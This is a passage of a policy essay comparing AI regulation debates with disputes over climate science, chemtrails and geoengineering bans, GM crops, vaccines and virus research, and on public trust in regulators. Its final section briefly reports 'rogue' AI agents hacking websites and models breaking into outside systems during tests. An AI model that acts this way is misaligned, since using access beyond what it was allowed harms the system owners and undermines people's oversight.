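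Overall trust in scientists did not collapse. Americans still trusted them more than any other source on global warming, and 76% did so in May 2011. In Britain, YouGov found in 2012 and 2013 that the public trusted scientists more than other groups to tell the truth about the climate. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) describes an analysis that treated certain web searches as a sign of climate scepticism. Those searches were more common in the year before the affair than in the year after. But searches measure curiosity better than trust, and an average can hide lasting damage among conservatives, who now rate climate scientists far lower than liberals do.

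People who believe in conspiracy theories are more likely to doubt climate science in some countries but not in others. Among Americans surveyed in 2016, belief in four conspiracy theories unrelated to science, such as a plot to kill Princess Diana, correlated at 0.22 with doubt that humans are causing climate change. The correlation was similar in Singapore (0.19), but close to zero in Britain and Sweden. In Canada and Mexico it was −0.16, so believers there were slightly more likely to accept the science. Each national sample had only about 160 people, so the individual figures are rough, but the average for the 24 countries and territories other than the United States was −0.02.

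What political leaders and industries tell people probably matters more. American politicians and think tanks had spent years attacking climate science. By contrast, no popular movement of ozone sceptics appeared after scientists warned in the 1970s that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer. Some manufacturers objected, but the chemicals were fairly cheap to replace, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use.

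### Chemtrails and solar geoengineering

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would put reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally and cooled the world by about 0.5°C for roughly two years. No one has tried it deliberately at a large scale. Hiar (2026), in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, says the main fears are that it could harm the ozone layer, alter weather patterns and cause conflict between countries. Temperatures could also rise very quickly if somebody started and then suddenly stopped.

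Some concerns about weather modification don't depend on a secret plot. Few rules cover it. The legal scholars Hester and Segall (2026) explain in *The Case Against Blanket Bans* that people who modify the weather in the United States must report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which has no power to stop them. Government auditors estimated in February 2026 that 78% of the initial reports contained an error. Start-ups are raising money, and Lazard (2026) warns in *Planetary Power* that governments and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage.

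Believers in the chemtrails theory say the white trails behind aircraft contain toxic chemicals that the government or a hidden organisation is spraying to control the weather, people's minds or the size of the population. The trails are condensed water. For the theory to be true, people working on tens of thousands of flights a day would have to keep the secret.

Tingley and Wagner (2017), in *Solar geoengineering and the chemtrails conspiracy on social media*, reported a 2016 poll of 1,000 Americans. When asked whether the government has a secret programme that uses planes to put harmful chemicals into the air, 9% said this was completely true and 19% somewhat true. The total rose to 39% when it included the best guesses of people who had first said they were unsure. The theory was about equally popular with Democrats and Republicans. However, the question came after ten minutes of questions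 about solar geoengineering, which may have made a secret programme sound more plausible.

Tingley and Wagner also used an algorithm to sort more than five million English-language posts, most of them tweets, from May 2008 to May 2017. It classed 61% as spreading the conspiracy theory, 8% as critical of geoengineering for other reasons, 6% as neutral reporting on the science and under 1% as favourable. The remaining 25% were off topic. Conspiracy posts made up about four fifths of the on-topic posts. But "chemtrails" was one of the eleven search terms, so the researchers collected many posts because they mentioned the theory.

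*Attention, sentiments and emotions towards emerging climate technologies on Twitter*, a later analysis, found a smaller share. Keywords linked to conspiracy theories appeared in 30% of tweets about geoengineering in general and 16% of tweets about reflecting sunlight. The keyword filter caught only about two thirds of the conspiracy tweets identified by hand, so the share for geoengineering in general may have been nearer 45%. Both shares tended to fall from about 2016. Even at the lower estimates, someone who looked up geoengineering on Twitter would often have come across the theory.

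*Conspiracy spillovers and geoengineering* (Debnath, Reiner and colleagues, 2023) analysed 814,924 English-language tweets from 2009 to 2021 that used #geoengineering, and mapped which other hashtags appeared with it. In tweets that mentioned the United States, the chemtrails theory was linked to QAnon, the "deep state" and opposition to COVID-19 vaccines. In tweets that mentioned India, it was linked to 5G and to tensions with China and Pakistan. Debnath and colleagues call this "spillover". The hashtags show that the theories appeared together, but not that one led people to another.

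Negative emotions in the tweets became more common after scientists announced experiments, and positive ones after announcements about how to govern the technology. This suggests that people reacted better to rules than to experiments, although the software used to measure emotion could not recognise sarcasm, so its results are rough. The biggest surge in tweets came in 2017, when Harvard researchers launched a project to release a small amount of material from a balloon. Bill Gates, a favourite target of conspiracy theorists, was among the funders. Environmental groups later helped to stop a planned test flight in Sweden, so ordinary opponents and conspiracy theorists were fighting the same experiment.

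### Three state bans

Tennessee passed the first state ban in April 2024. SRM360 (2025), a nonprofit that provides information on reflecting sunlight, quotes the main provision, which prohibits the intentional release of chemicals or apparatus into the air with the "express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". Someone worried only about start-ups could support that. But Serrano, in *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law*, points to a passage stating that "it is documented" that the federal government "may conduct geoengineering experiments". "May" could mean that the government is allowed to run such experiments or that it possibly does, and a believer in chemtrails could take the passage as official confirmation.

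Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida repealed its licensing system and made it a felony, with fines of up to $100,000, to release substances intended to change the weather, climate or sunlight. The sponsor, Republican state senator Ileana Garcia, said her purpose was "to separate fact from fiction", according to Florida Politics. The Daily Climate also quoted her as saying there was "a lot of unauthorized activity" that nobody regulated. The state must investigate residents' complaints, and public airports lose state funding unless they file monthly reports on aircraft equipped to release such substances. Governor Ron DeSantis supported Garcia's bill but objected that the state House version might allow some geoengineering.

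Hester and Segall found no documented violations of the Florida law by July 2026. They say the banned activity had never taken place in the state, whose environment department had received no applications to modify the weather in 68 years. Florida has carried out a rough test of the chemtrails theory by running a website for reports of suspicious skies and having airports check for equipment, and it has found nothing. Keeley's account of how conspiracy theories grow suggests that committed believers would respond by deciding that the investigators were part of the plot. Florida's attorney general gave them little reason to reconsider when he blamed floods in Texas on cloud seeding, which releases particles into clouds to produce rain. Meteorologists refuted his claim within hours.

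SRM360 reports that Louisiana's ban baffled experts because the problem it targeted did not exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* compares Florida's success in preventing geoengineering to that of a law against floating rocks. The federation wants research to go ahead, as do Hester and Segall, who object that many bills could criminalize running a computer model. That criticism applies more to some of the failed bills than to the Tennessee and Florida laws, which apply only when something is released into the air.

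Their complaint about oversight is more persuasive. A state that issues permits can allow harmless experiments, refuse dangerous ones, and require scientists to publish their plans and results, while a state with a blanket ban can only refuse. Supporters of a ban may want every experiment refused, but a ban will not keep out particles released over another state or country.

Scientists and companies gave the campaign some help. University of Washington researchers planned to spray sea-salt particles into the air in Alameda, California, without telling the public or local leaders well in advance. The city council voted unanimously against the experiment. The federation says council members objected to the lack of notice rather than to the idea itself. It also criticizes Make Sunsets, a start-up that released small amounts of material without seeking public support. Neither project was part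 of a plot to poison anyone, but both were real examples of people pursuing atmospheric experiments without asking the public first.

Anti-vaccination organisations coordinated some of the state campaigns, and many MAHA supporters backed the bills. The campaigns have had less success since 2025. Hester and Segall counted 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, but SRM360 reports that only Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have passed bans. By the Federation of American Scientists' count, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills in the 2026 sessions and passed one. The one that passed may have been a weaker measure than a ban, such as the resolution opposing geoengineering that New Hampshire's House passed in March (Citizens Count, *HR 35 (2026)*, 2026). The federation's *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) reports that Alaska has moved from a ban towards closely supervised permits.

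Wyoming's legislators rejected a ban in February 2026. One Republican opponent thought the least populous state had little chance of affecting something global. But a year earlier, some of the lawmakers behind similar bills had ended Wyoming's cloud seeding from aircraft and its funding for seeding from the ground, Wyoming Public Media (2026) reported. Their campaign was inspired by a programme that does not exist, but cloud seeding is real, and western states have used it openly for decades to get more water.

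*How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) describes The GeoFight, a group launched in February 2026 whose leaders claim that aircraft spray communities with toxins. The group is now preparing to sue start-ups that actually want to reflect sunlight. A court could find that such a company had broken the law, regardless of what the plaintiffs believe about chemtrails.

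### Comparing climate and AI

AI safety researchers already face the accusation that climate scientists faced in 2009, that they exaggerate a danger for their own benefit. Selected lines from their private messages and closed meetings could also look like evidence of a plot if leaked. The emails stolen from climate scientists did most of their damage among people already politically inclined to distrust climate science. Ideology has much less influence on how Americans rate AI scientists, so a similar scandal would have less existing hostility to build on, though it could create some if one party's leaders took up the accusation.

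Climate scientists had an advantage that AI safety researchers lack. Several groups had measured global warming independently, and nearly all climate scientists agreed that people were causing it, so the case did not depend on whether Jones was honest. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. They can repeat each other's tests of existing models, but predicting a loss of control from those tests takes judgement. If a prominent safety researcher turned out to have faked results, the public would have fewer independent reasons to keep taking the danger seriously.

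The fossil fuel and AI industries also behave differently. Fossil fuel companies stood to lose a lot from climate policy, and some funded groups that cast doubt on the science. The heads of the largest AI companies have signed warnings about their own products, though some of the industry's money goes to fighting regulation. A person who distrusts big business could therefore side with climate scientists against the oil companies, but might dismiss a warning about AI because a big business issued it, or fear AI more because even its makers are worried.

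Solar geoengineering resembles AI more closely in this respect. Private companies are developing a powerful technology with little federal oversight, and conspiracy theorists claim that the powerful already use it to harm people in secret. But most people rarely think about geoengineering, so conspiracy theorists could dominate the discussion more easily. Far more people have heard of AI and worry about it for ordinary reasons. Tennessee and Florida also gave up little by banning geoengineering, because nobody there depended on it. AI has customers, rich investors and a president who promotes it, so a purely symbolic ban on AI would meet much more resistance.

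The populist allies of AI safety groups have mostly asked for rules closer to a permit system than to Florida's ban. The approval process that Humans First proposed in its May 2026 letter would let regulators treat a harmless model differently from a dangerous one. Even the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which called for a ban, set conditions for lifting it, while Florida's law sets none.

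## What happened in the disputes over GM crops, vaccines and virus research?

Conspiracy theories circulated in all three disputes but affected regulation differently. They had little visible influence on laws about genetically modified (GM) food. In vaccine policy, people who distrusted the US health agencies took charge of them. In virus research, scientists applied the term "conspiracy theory" to a possibility nobody had ruled out, and the debate about safer research became tied to a fight over who caused the pandemic.

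### Genetically modified crops

Farmers began to grow GM crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of these crops survive a weedkiller or produce a protein that kills insects. Monsanto, the American company that led the market, sold the weedkiller glyphosate and patented soybeans that tolerated it. Farmers who bought the beans had to promise not to replant seed from their harvest, and Monsanto sued some who replanted it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Monsanto in its case against an Indiana farmer. A person could object to this much corporate control over seed and still think the food was safe.

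Others thought the food was dangerous. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research in 2016 and found no good evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. Someone who still believes they are riskier is probably mistaken, but that belief is a conspiracy theory only if it includes a plot. Some writers alleged one, including William Engdahl, whose book *Seeds of Destruction* (2007) presented GM seed as part of a wealthy elite's plan to reduce the world's population. The later claim that AI is a depopulation scheme is similar.

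Monsanto gave people some reason for suspicion. In an email that became public during lawsuits in 2017, one of its scientists recalled that company staff had written a safety review of glyphosate that outside experts signed. This was real concealment, but it concerned a weedkiller, and the obvious motive was to protect sales.

Lewandowsky, Gignac and Oberauer (2013), in *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science*, tested how closely belief in conspiracy theories correlates with rejection of GM food, vaccines and climate science. In June 2012 they surveyed 1,001 Americans from an online panel. To measure conspiracy belief, they asked about six theories unrelated to these subjects, such as the claim that a film studio staged the moon landings. They also asked five questions about each scientific subject. The table shows how acceptance of each subject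 correlated with conspiracy belief and with conservative views.

| Acceptance of | Correlation with conspiracy belief | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | −0.52 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| GM food | −0.13 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Climate science | −0.09 | −0.73 |

Conspiracy belief and acceptance of vaccines shared about 27% of their variation. Conspiracy belief and acceptance of GM food shared less than 2%, even though the researchers corrected for measurement error, which tends to make correlations larger than those from raw questionnaire scores.

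Doubts about GM food were too common to come mainly from conspiracy believers. Only 20% of the sample agreed that genetic modification of food is safe and reliable, while 76% said this about vaccines. Some reasonable caution was also counted as rejection of science, such as disagreeing that the effects of genetic modification "have been tested exhaustively in the lab".

The American GM labelling law of 2016 seems to owe little to conspiracy belief. Around nine in ten Americans told pollsters they wanted labels on GM food, and people can want to know what is in their food without believing that anyone is poisoning it. Vermont's labelling law took effect that July, and food manufacturers did not want to print different packaging for different states. Congress then passed a national standard that overrode state laws and let companies use a symbol or a scannable code instead of words. Many label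 campaigners opposed it as too weak. Believers in a poisoning plot may have strengthened the campaign, but manufacturers had more influence on the result.

European rules are stricter, and most of the reasons are public. The European Community passed its first law on releasing GM organisms in 1990, before the crops reached the market. In March 1996, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". The first large shipments of GM soybeans arrived that autumn, when Europeans had good reason to doubt official assurances about food.

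The EU approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004. It also required labels, and since 2015 it has let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety. BSE (mad cow disease) and a general preference for precaution explain most of this caution, though nobody seems to have measured how much came from belief in a conspiracy. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants.

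### Vaccines

In 2012 people who rejected vaccines had little power, and the best-known study supporting them had been discredited. In 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* had published a study of 12 children by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, which suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might cause autism. Large studies found no such link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then an environmental lawyer, had claimed since 2005 that US officials were hiding evidence that a mercury-based preservative in vaccines harmed children.

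The pandemic brought the movement new allies, including people who accepted older vaccines but objected to COVID-19 mandates. Kennedy ran for president, then suspended his campaign in August 2024 and endorsed Trump, who made him health secretary. The movement gained office through this alliance, without persuading most of the public. In spring 2026, 77% of Americans still thought parents should have to vaccinate children who attend school, according to a poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation (2026). Among supporters of Kennedy's wider "Make America Healthy Again" agenda, 77% were confident that the MMR vaccine is safe for children, according to KFF (2026), a health research organisation.

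Kennedy's department first targeted mRNA vaccines, which trigger an immune response by instructing the body to make a fragment of a virus. In May 2025 it revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August it announced it was ending 22 more projects, worth nearly $500 million, at BARDA, the federal agency that funds pandemic defences. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists a terminated contract with Emory University and rejected or cancelled proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur. Some contracts in their final stages could continue, but the department would start no new mRNA projects, according to ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025).

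The department's stated reason was that these vaccines do not work well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. This is an ordinary scientific claim that does not depend on a plot, and it is partly right, because protection against catching COVID-19 fades within months. But protection against severe illness lasts longer. A pandemic agency was paying for mRNA vaccines because manufacturers can redesign them quickly when a new virus appears.

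Changing vaccine recommendations was harder because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had for decades acted on the advice of an independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. On 9 June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members. He named the first replacements two days later, although the usual selection process takes about two years. The new panel voted to leave COVID-19 vaccination, and hepatitis B vaccination for most newborns, for patients or parents to decide with a doctor. On 5 January 2026 the CDC issued a new childhood schedule without consulting even the new panel. Together with changes from the previous autumn, this schedule cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11.

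Kennedy predicted that the new schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". Among Americans who had heard about it, KFF found that 53% trusted federal health agencies less as a result and 14% trusted them more. Even MAHA supporters were evenly split, with 28% trusting the agencies more and 27% less. The Harvard and de Beaumont poll found a large fall in the share of people who trust the CDC's health recommendations:

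| Group | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 77% | 50% |
| Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% |

Democrats lost trust in the CDC much faster than Republicans gained it. On KFF's narrower question about trust in the CDC's vaccine information, Republican trust fell from 51% in April 2025 to 43% in January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. It seems that people who have distrusted an agency for years do not start to trust it just because someone who shares their suspicions is in charge. People who used to trust it now have doubts. In the Harvard poll, 68% said the agencies' recommendations were too influenced by their leaders' personal beliefs.

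Views of vaccines have also become more partisan since Lewandowsky and colleagues found no significant correlation between those views and conservatism. By January 2026, 79% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans were confident that the COVID-19 vaccine is safe for children. The split is mostly over newer or recently disputed vaccines. At least eight in ten supporters of each party were still confident in the polio and MMR vaccines.

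The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over the changes. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments and the new panel's votes while the case continues. Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) explains his reasons. Several laws require insurers and public programmes to cover the vaccines that the panel recommends, so Murphy held that the CDC could not bypass the panel. Another law requires advisory committees to have a fair balance of views, and only six of the 15 new members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines.

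Murphy's order brought back the June 2024 schedule but left nobody able to update it. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained on the government's behalf that a single judge "has frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that by the hearing on 6 October the panel had not met since the ruling. The government appealed against the block on the appointees but not against the suspension of the later schedule. The chief appeals judge, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained the legal basis for the block.

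On 10 August, Trump tried to bypass the dispute with an executive order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026). It recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children and advises states to consider changing their school requirements. It also calls for splitting the MMR vaccine into three shots once separate ones are available in the United States, although decades of research have shown that the combined vaccine is safe and effective (*Trump issues executive order aimed at rewriting childhood vaccine schedule*, Scientific American, 2026). The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own schedule, which covers 18 diseases, according to YubaNet. American parents can therefore find three different schedules, one restored by the court, one from the president and one from the paediatricians.

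### Virus research

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The rumours at the time ranged from an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, to the deliberate release of a bioweapon. The scientists used one phrase for all of them, but only the bioweapon story depends on a plot to do harm. Officials might have hidden a laboratory accident afterwards, but that would not mean they had intended harm.

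The signatories wanted to defend Chinese colleagues who were facing hostile rumours while they fought the outbreak. They declared no competing interests, even though one of them, Peter Daszak, led EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed US research money to the Wuhan institute. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know later obtained emails about the statement. One email, in the group's *A Statement in support of the scientists, public health and medical professionals* (2021), shows a draft circulating with EcoHealth staff copied in. In the covering note, the sender complains that rumours were targeting scientists "with whom we've collaborated for many years". In June 2021 *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from Daszak.

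By then the laboratory hypothesis had returned to serious debate. Eighteen scientists wrote in the journal *Science* in May 2021 that natural and laboratory origins both remained possible, and they called for a proper investigation. That month, Facebook stopped removing posts that called the virus man-made. Michael Worobey, one of the 18, had called for an investigation without committing himself to the accident theory, and he later published some of the main evidence for a natural origin.

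The early dismissal reduced trust because the scientists had claimed more certainty than they had. People who had wondered about an accident learned first that prominent scientists had grouped them with believers in a bioweapon, then that one of those scientists had an undeclared interest, and finally that other experts considered their question reasonable. Anyone who wanted to claim that scientists were hiding the truth now had a real example to cite. It is hard to say by how much the dismissal reduced trust. Pew found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023, but school closures, masks and vaccine mandates also angered people in those years.

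The origin of the virus is still unknown. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan market in Wuhan, including cases with no known link to it. Samples from stalls there contained both the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and doctors may have found more cases nearby because they were looking there.

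The evidence for an accident is circumstantial. The outbreak began in a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory, and in 2018 EcoHealth and its partners, including the Wuhan institute, had proposed altering related viruses. Some scientists find the proposed changes suspiciously similar to a feature of the pandemic virus. But the US defence research agency refused to fund the proposal, and no public evidence shows that the institute had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak.

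In June 2025 an expert group at the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence leaned towards a natural origin. The group could not rule out an accident, partly because China had not shared the data it requested. Among US intelligence agencies, the CIA, the FBI and the Energy Department favour a laboratory origin and others favour a natural one, mostly with low confidence. The agencies agree that the virus was not a bioweapon.

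The case for controlling dangerous virus research does not depend on the answer. In 2011 scientists made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. This is called gain-of-function research because it gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Scientists do it partly to learn which natural viruses might become dangerous. In 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments.

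On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order restricting gain-of-function research. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) blames the Biden administration for lax oversight in the United States. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the order ends federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and in other countries with too little oversight. Trump signed the order one day before a 2024 policy on risky biological research was due to take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* says he gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy.

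Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* objects to the order's justification. That is a weak reason to reject the order, because an experiment can be too dangerous whether or not an earlier one caused a pandemic. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* is more useful. NTI, a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, welcomed some of the order's steps but warned that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics. This criticism is about which experiments to stop, which people can discuss without agreeing on what happened in Wuhan.

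### Comparing the three cases with AI

In surveys, worry about AI looks more like worry about GM food than like rejection of vaccines. Worry about AI is common in both parties, and Stein and colleagues found only a weak link between conspiracy mentality and dislike of AI. The history of vaccines suggests that the parties could diverge on AI if their leaders took opposite sides. People who distrust GM food can often avoid it by reading the label, but nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe. Labeling AI content may satisfy people who want to know whether a chatbot wrote an article, but it would do little for people who fear extinction.

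Most scientists who study GM food and vaccines consider the approved products safe, so people who distrust experts have a reason to be more afraid. By contrast, some of the most respected AI researchers warn of catastrophe. Someone who distrusts scientists might therefore dismiss the danger, or might believe in it and suspect the scientists of helping to create it.

The vaccine case is a warning to safety groups that hope to get a regulator through a populist alliance. Allies who help create an agency may later run it and distrust its experts. So far the aims differ. Kennedy's department withdrew recommendations that protected people, while Bannon and the other signers of the May letter asked for more testing. But officials who believed AI companies were part of a plot could still use testing powers to punish companies they disliked, while ignoring evidence about which models were dangerous.

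Murphy could suspend Kennedy's changes because Congress had written the vaccine panel into several laws and required advisory committees to be balanced. AI testing under Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary, which gives a court much less to enforce. A new AI regulator would also lack the decades of experience and public trust that the CDC had before the pandemic.

Virus research is the closest comparison, because in both disputes a possible accident is easy to confuse with a deliberate attack. Critics who call AI catastrophe concern a conspiracy theory repeat the mistake in the *Lancet* statement. Safety researchers could also make it by dismissing every accusation against AI companies as a conspiracy theory. Some accusations are well supported, such as the claim that the companies hold back stronger models. Researchers who defend a company's safety record should say whether the company pays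 them, just as Daszak should have disclosed his organisation's links to Wuhan.

Investigators of COVID-19's origin are trying to reconstruct a single past event, and China controls much of the evidence. AI researchers are mostly arguing about something that has not happened, so they cannot settle the argument by finding evidence such as an infected animal or a laboratory notebook.

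## Does broad but mistrustful support make AI regulation more legitimate?

Support from people who distrust the government can help an AI law pass and make it harder to dismiss as one party's project. Such support is less likely to make those people accept the decisions of the agency that enforces the law. Most of this mistrust has little to do with conspiracy theories, and the sponsors of the main federal AI bills of 2026 gave ordinary reasons for proposing them.

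A rule is legitimate if people accept it as rightfully made and worth obeying, even when they dislike it, as they might a tax. A popular ban can lack legitimacy if a council passed it without telling anyone. Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three parts. Fritz Scharpf distinguished whether people had a say in a decision from whether the decision solves their problem, and Vivien Schmidt later added whether the procedure was fair, open and informed. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler found that Chicago residents' views of the authorities depended more on fair treatment than on getting the result they wanted.

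### The 99 to 1 vote

In spring 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's main budget bill. Supporters of the ban wanted one set of national rules instead of 50. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman known for her links to the QAnon conspiracy theory, voted for the bill and later admitted she hadn't known the 940-page text included the ban.

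Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* describes how the ban failed. By 30 June, Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had agreed on a weaker five-year version, which seemed to have enough votes. That morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, attacked the compromise on Steve Bannon's podcast. Davis said 3,000 people then contacted their senators 9,000 times. Blackburn abandoned the compromise that evening and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the ban. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

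It is hard to say how much of this was Bannon's doing. Republican staff, technology lobbyists and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute credited him and Davis, but Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had changed her mind. In the weeks before, 17 governors and 37 state attorneys general had written to Senate leaders to object. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also lists union leaders and left-wing Democrats as opponents. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the ban, told AP that Republican hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor".

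The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Blackburn and two other Republicans had joined the 47 Democrats, so one more vote was enough to defeat the ban. Once Susan Collins provided it, the remaining Republicans had little to gain by defending the ban, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The Senate then passed the rest of the budget bill by 51 votes to 50, according to Inside Privacy. The senators had also agreed only to leave states free to regulate AI, not on any particular rule.

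The episode still shows how conspiracy-minded supporters can strengthen the first part of legitimacy. People who think politics is rigged won by calling their senators, an ordinary political method. The danger is that a few thousand organised callers can outweigh many more people who never call. The winners may also have concluded that their say counted for little, because in December 2025 Trump signed an order telling his administration to challenge state AI laws in other ways. States that keep such laws could lose federal broadband money.

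### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that the callers held the more popular view. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states were less likely to support candidates who wanted to block state AI laws. The institute campaigns for AI rules, so it had an interest in this result.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked more generally what kind of regulation people want. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and war. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers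 varied these features at random to measure how much each affected people's choices.

The aim of the proposal mattered most. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the gap for either of the other features. Americans also preferred rules written by the government to rules written by companies.

Neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation, so people who distrust their government seem to want rules about as much as people who trust it. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules which match public preferences are more likely to "command public trust, sustain compliance, and endure politically". They base this on earlier research. Their own experiment did not test it, because respondents only compared outlines of rules and never had to accept a regulator's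 decision about a real product.

### Confidence in the regulator

In February 2026, 67% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, making Democrats the less confident party.

Many of these doubters still want more regulation. In the Annenberg survey of February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This group and the 74% of Democrats who did not trust the government to regulate AI well must overlap by at least 51% of the party, so about half of Democrats or more held both views. For Republicans, the figures of 53% and 61% give a minimum overlap of 14%. These estimates are rough because they combine two surveys. But strong conspiracy believers are only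 about a fifth of adults, so they cannot account for most of the mistrustful support among Democrats.

An experiment on food safety shows how this mistrust can affect a specific decision. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defended the spraying of citrus trees with antibiotics under both Trump and Joe Biden, using the same scientific evidence. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, recruited 5,566 Democrats online. They told most of them about possible risks of the spraying, then gave them the EPA's arguments that it was safe. Half of this group read that the agency had made the arguments under Trump, and the other half under Biden.

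| Response | EPA under Biden | EPA under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the spraying to stay legal | 28.6% | 21.1% |
| Average share of a $1 bonus donated to a group that opposes the spraying | 34.3% | 39.4% |

Participants also trusted the EPA's evaluation less when they read that it came from the Trump administration. In a control group that read about the spraying but not about the risks or the EPA's reply, 46.9% wanted the spraying to stay legal. Even under Biden, then, the agency's reassurance did not undo the worry that the list of risks had caused. The distrust had limits, since all three groups were willing to pay about the same for orange juice.

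An AI regulator could face a similar reaction whenever it clears a model for release. Burnitt and colleagues recruited only Democrats, so their experiment cannot show how Republicans would respond under a Democratic president. They also tested only reactions to an approval, and people might react differently to a rejection.

A change of president may reassure people who distrust the other party, but it would not reassure people who distrust every regulator. They may see even a passed safety test as a cover-up. Incident reports could also be misread. The US system for reporting health problems after vaccination accepts reports from anyone, without establishing the cause, and vaccine opponents have presented the raw totals as counts of people killed by vaccines. If AI companies had to report incidents publicly, the most honest company could look the most dangerous because it disclosed more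 of its incidents.

Suspicious people can also improve a procedure. *Real Fears, Travelling Facts* (Adhikari, 2026) describes a dispute in Hermantown, Minnesota, where residents say the city quietly changed its zoning rules to allow a data centre and did not disclose that it was for Google. The residents suspected concealment and found evidence for it in non-disclosure agreements the city had signed, which came to light only through public-records requests.

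Anger can also damage a procedure. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) reports that officials in Box Elder County, Utah, had moved the meeting on Kevin O'Leary's data centre to a fairground so that more people could attend. Shouting then drove the commissioners to vote online, so the opponents lost their audience and the decision looked less fair.

### Reasons given in bills and hearings

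Tennessee's geoengineering ban includes a passage that believers in chemtrails could take as official confirmation. The sponsors of the main federal AI bills have not cited a plot. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes three proposals that had sponsors from both parties in September:

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They cited incidents in which "rogue" AI agents had hacked into websites. Anthropic had by then disclosed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during tests.
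- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate.
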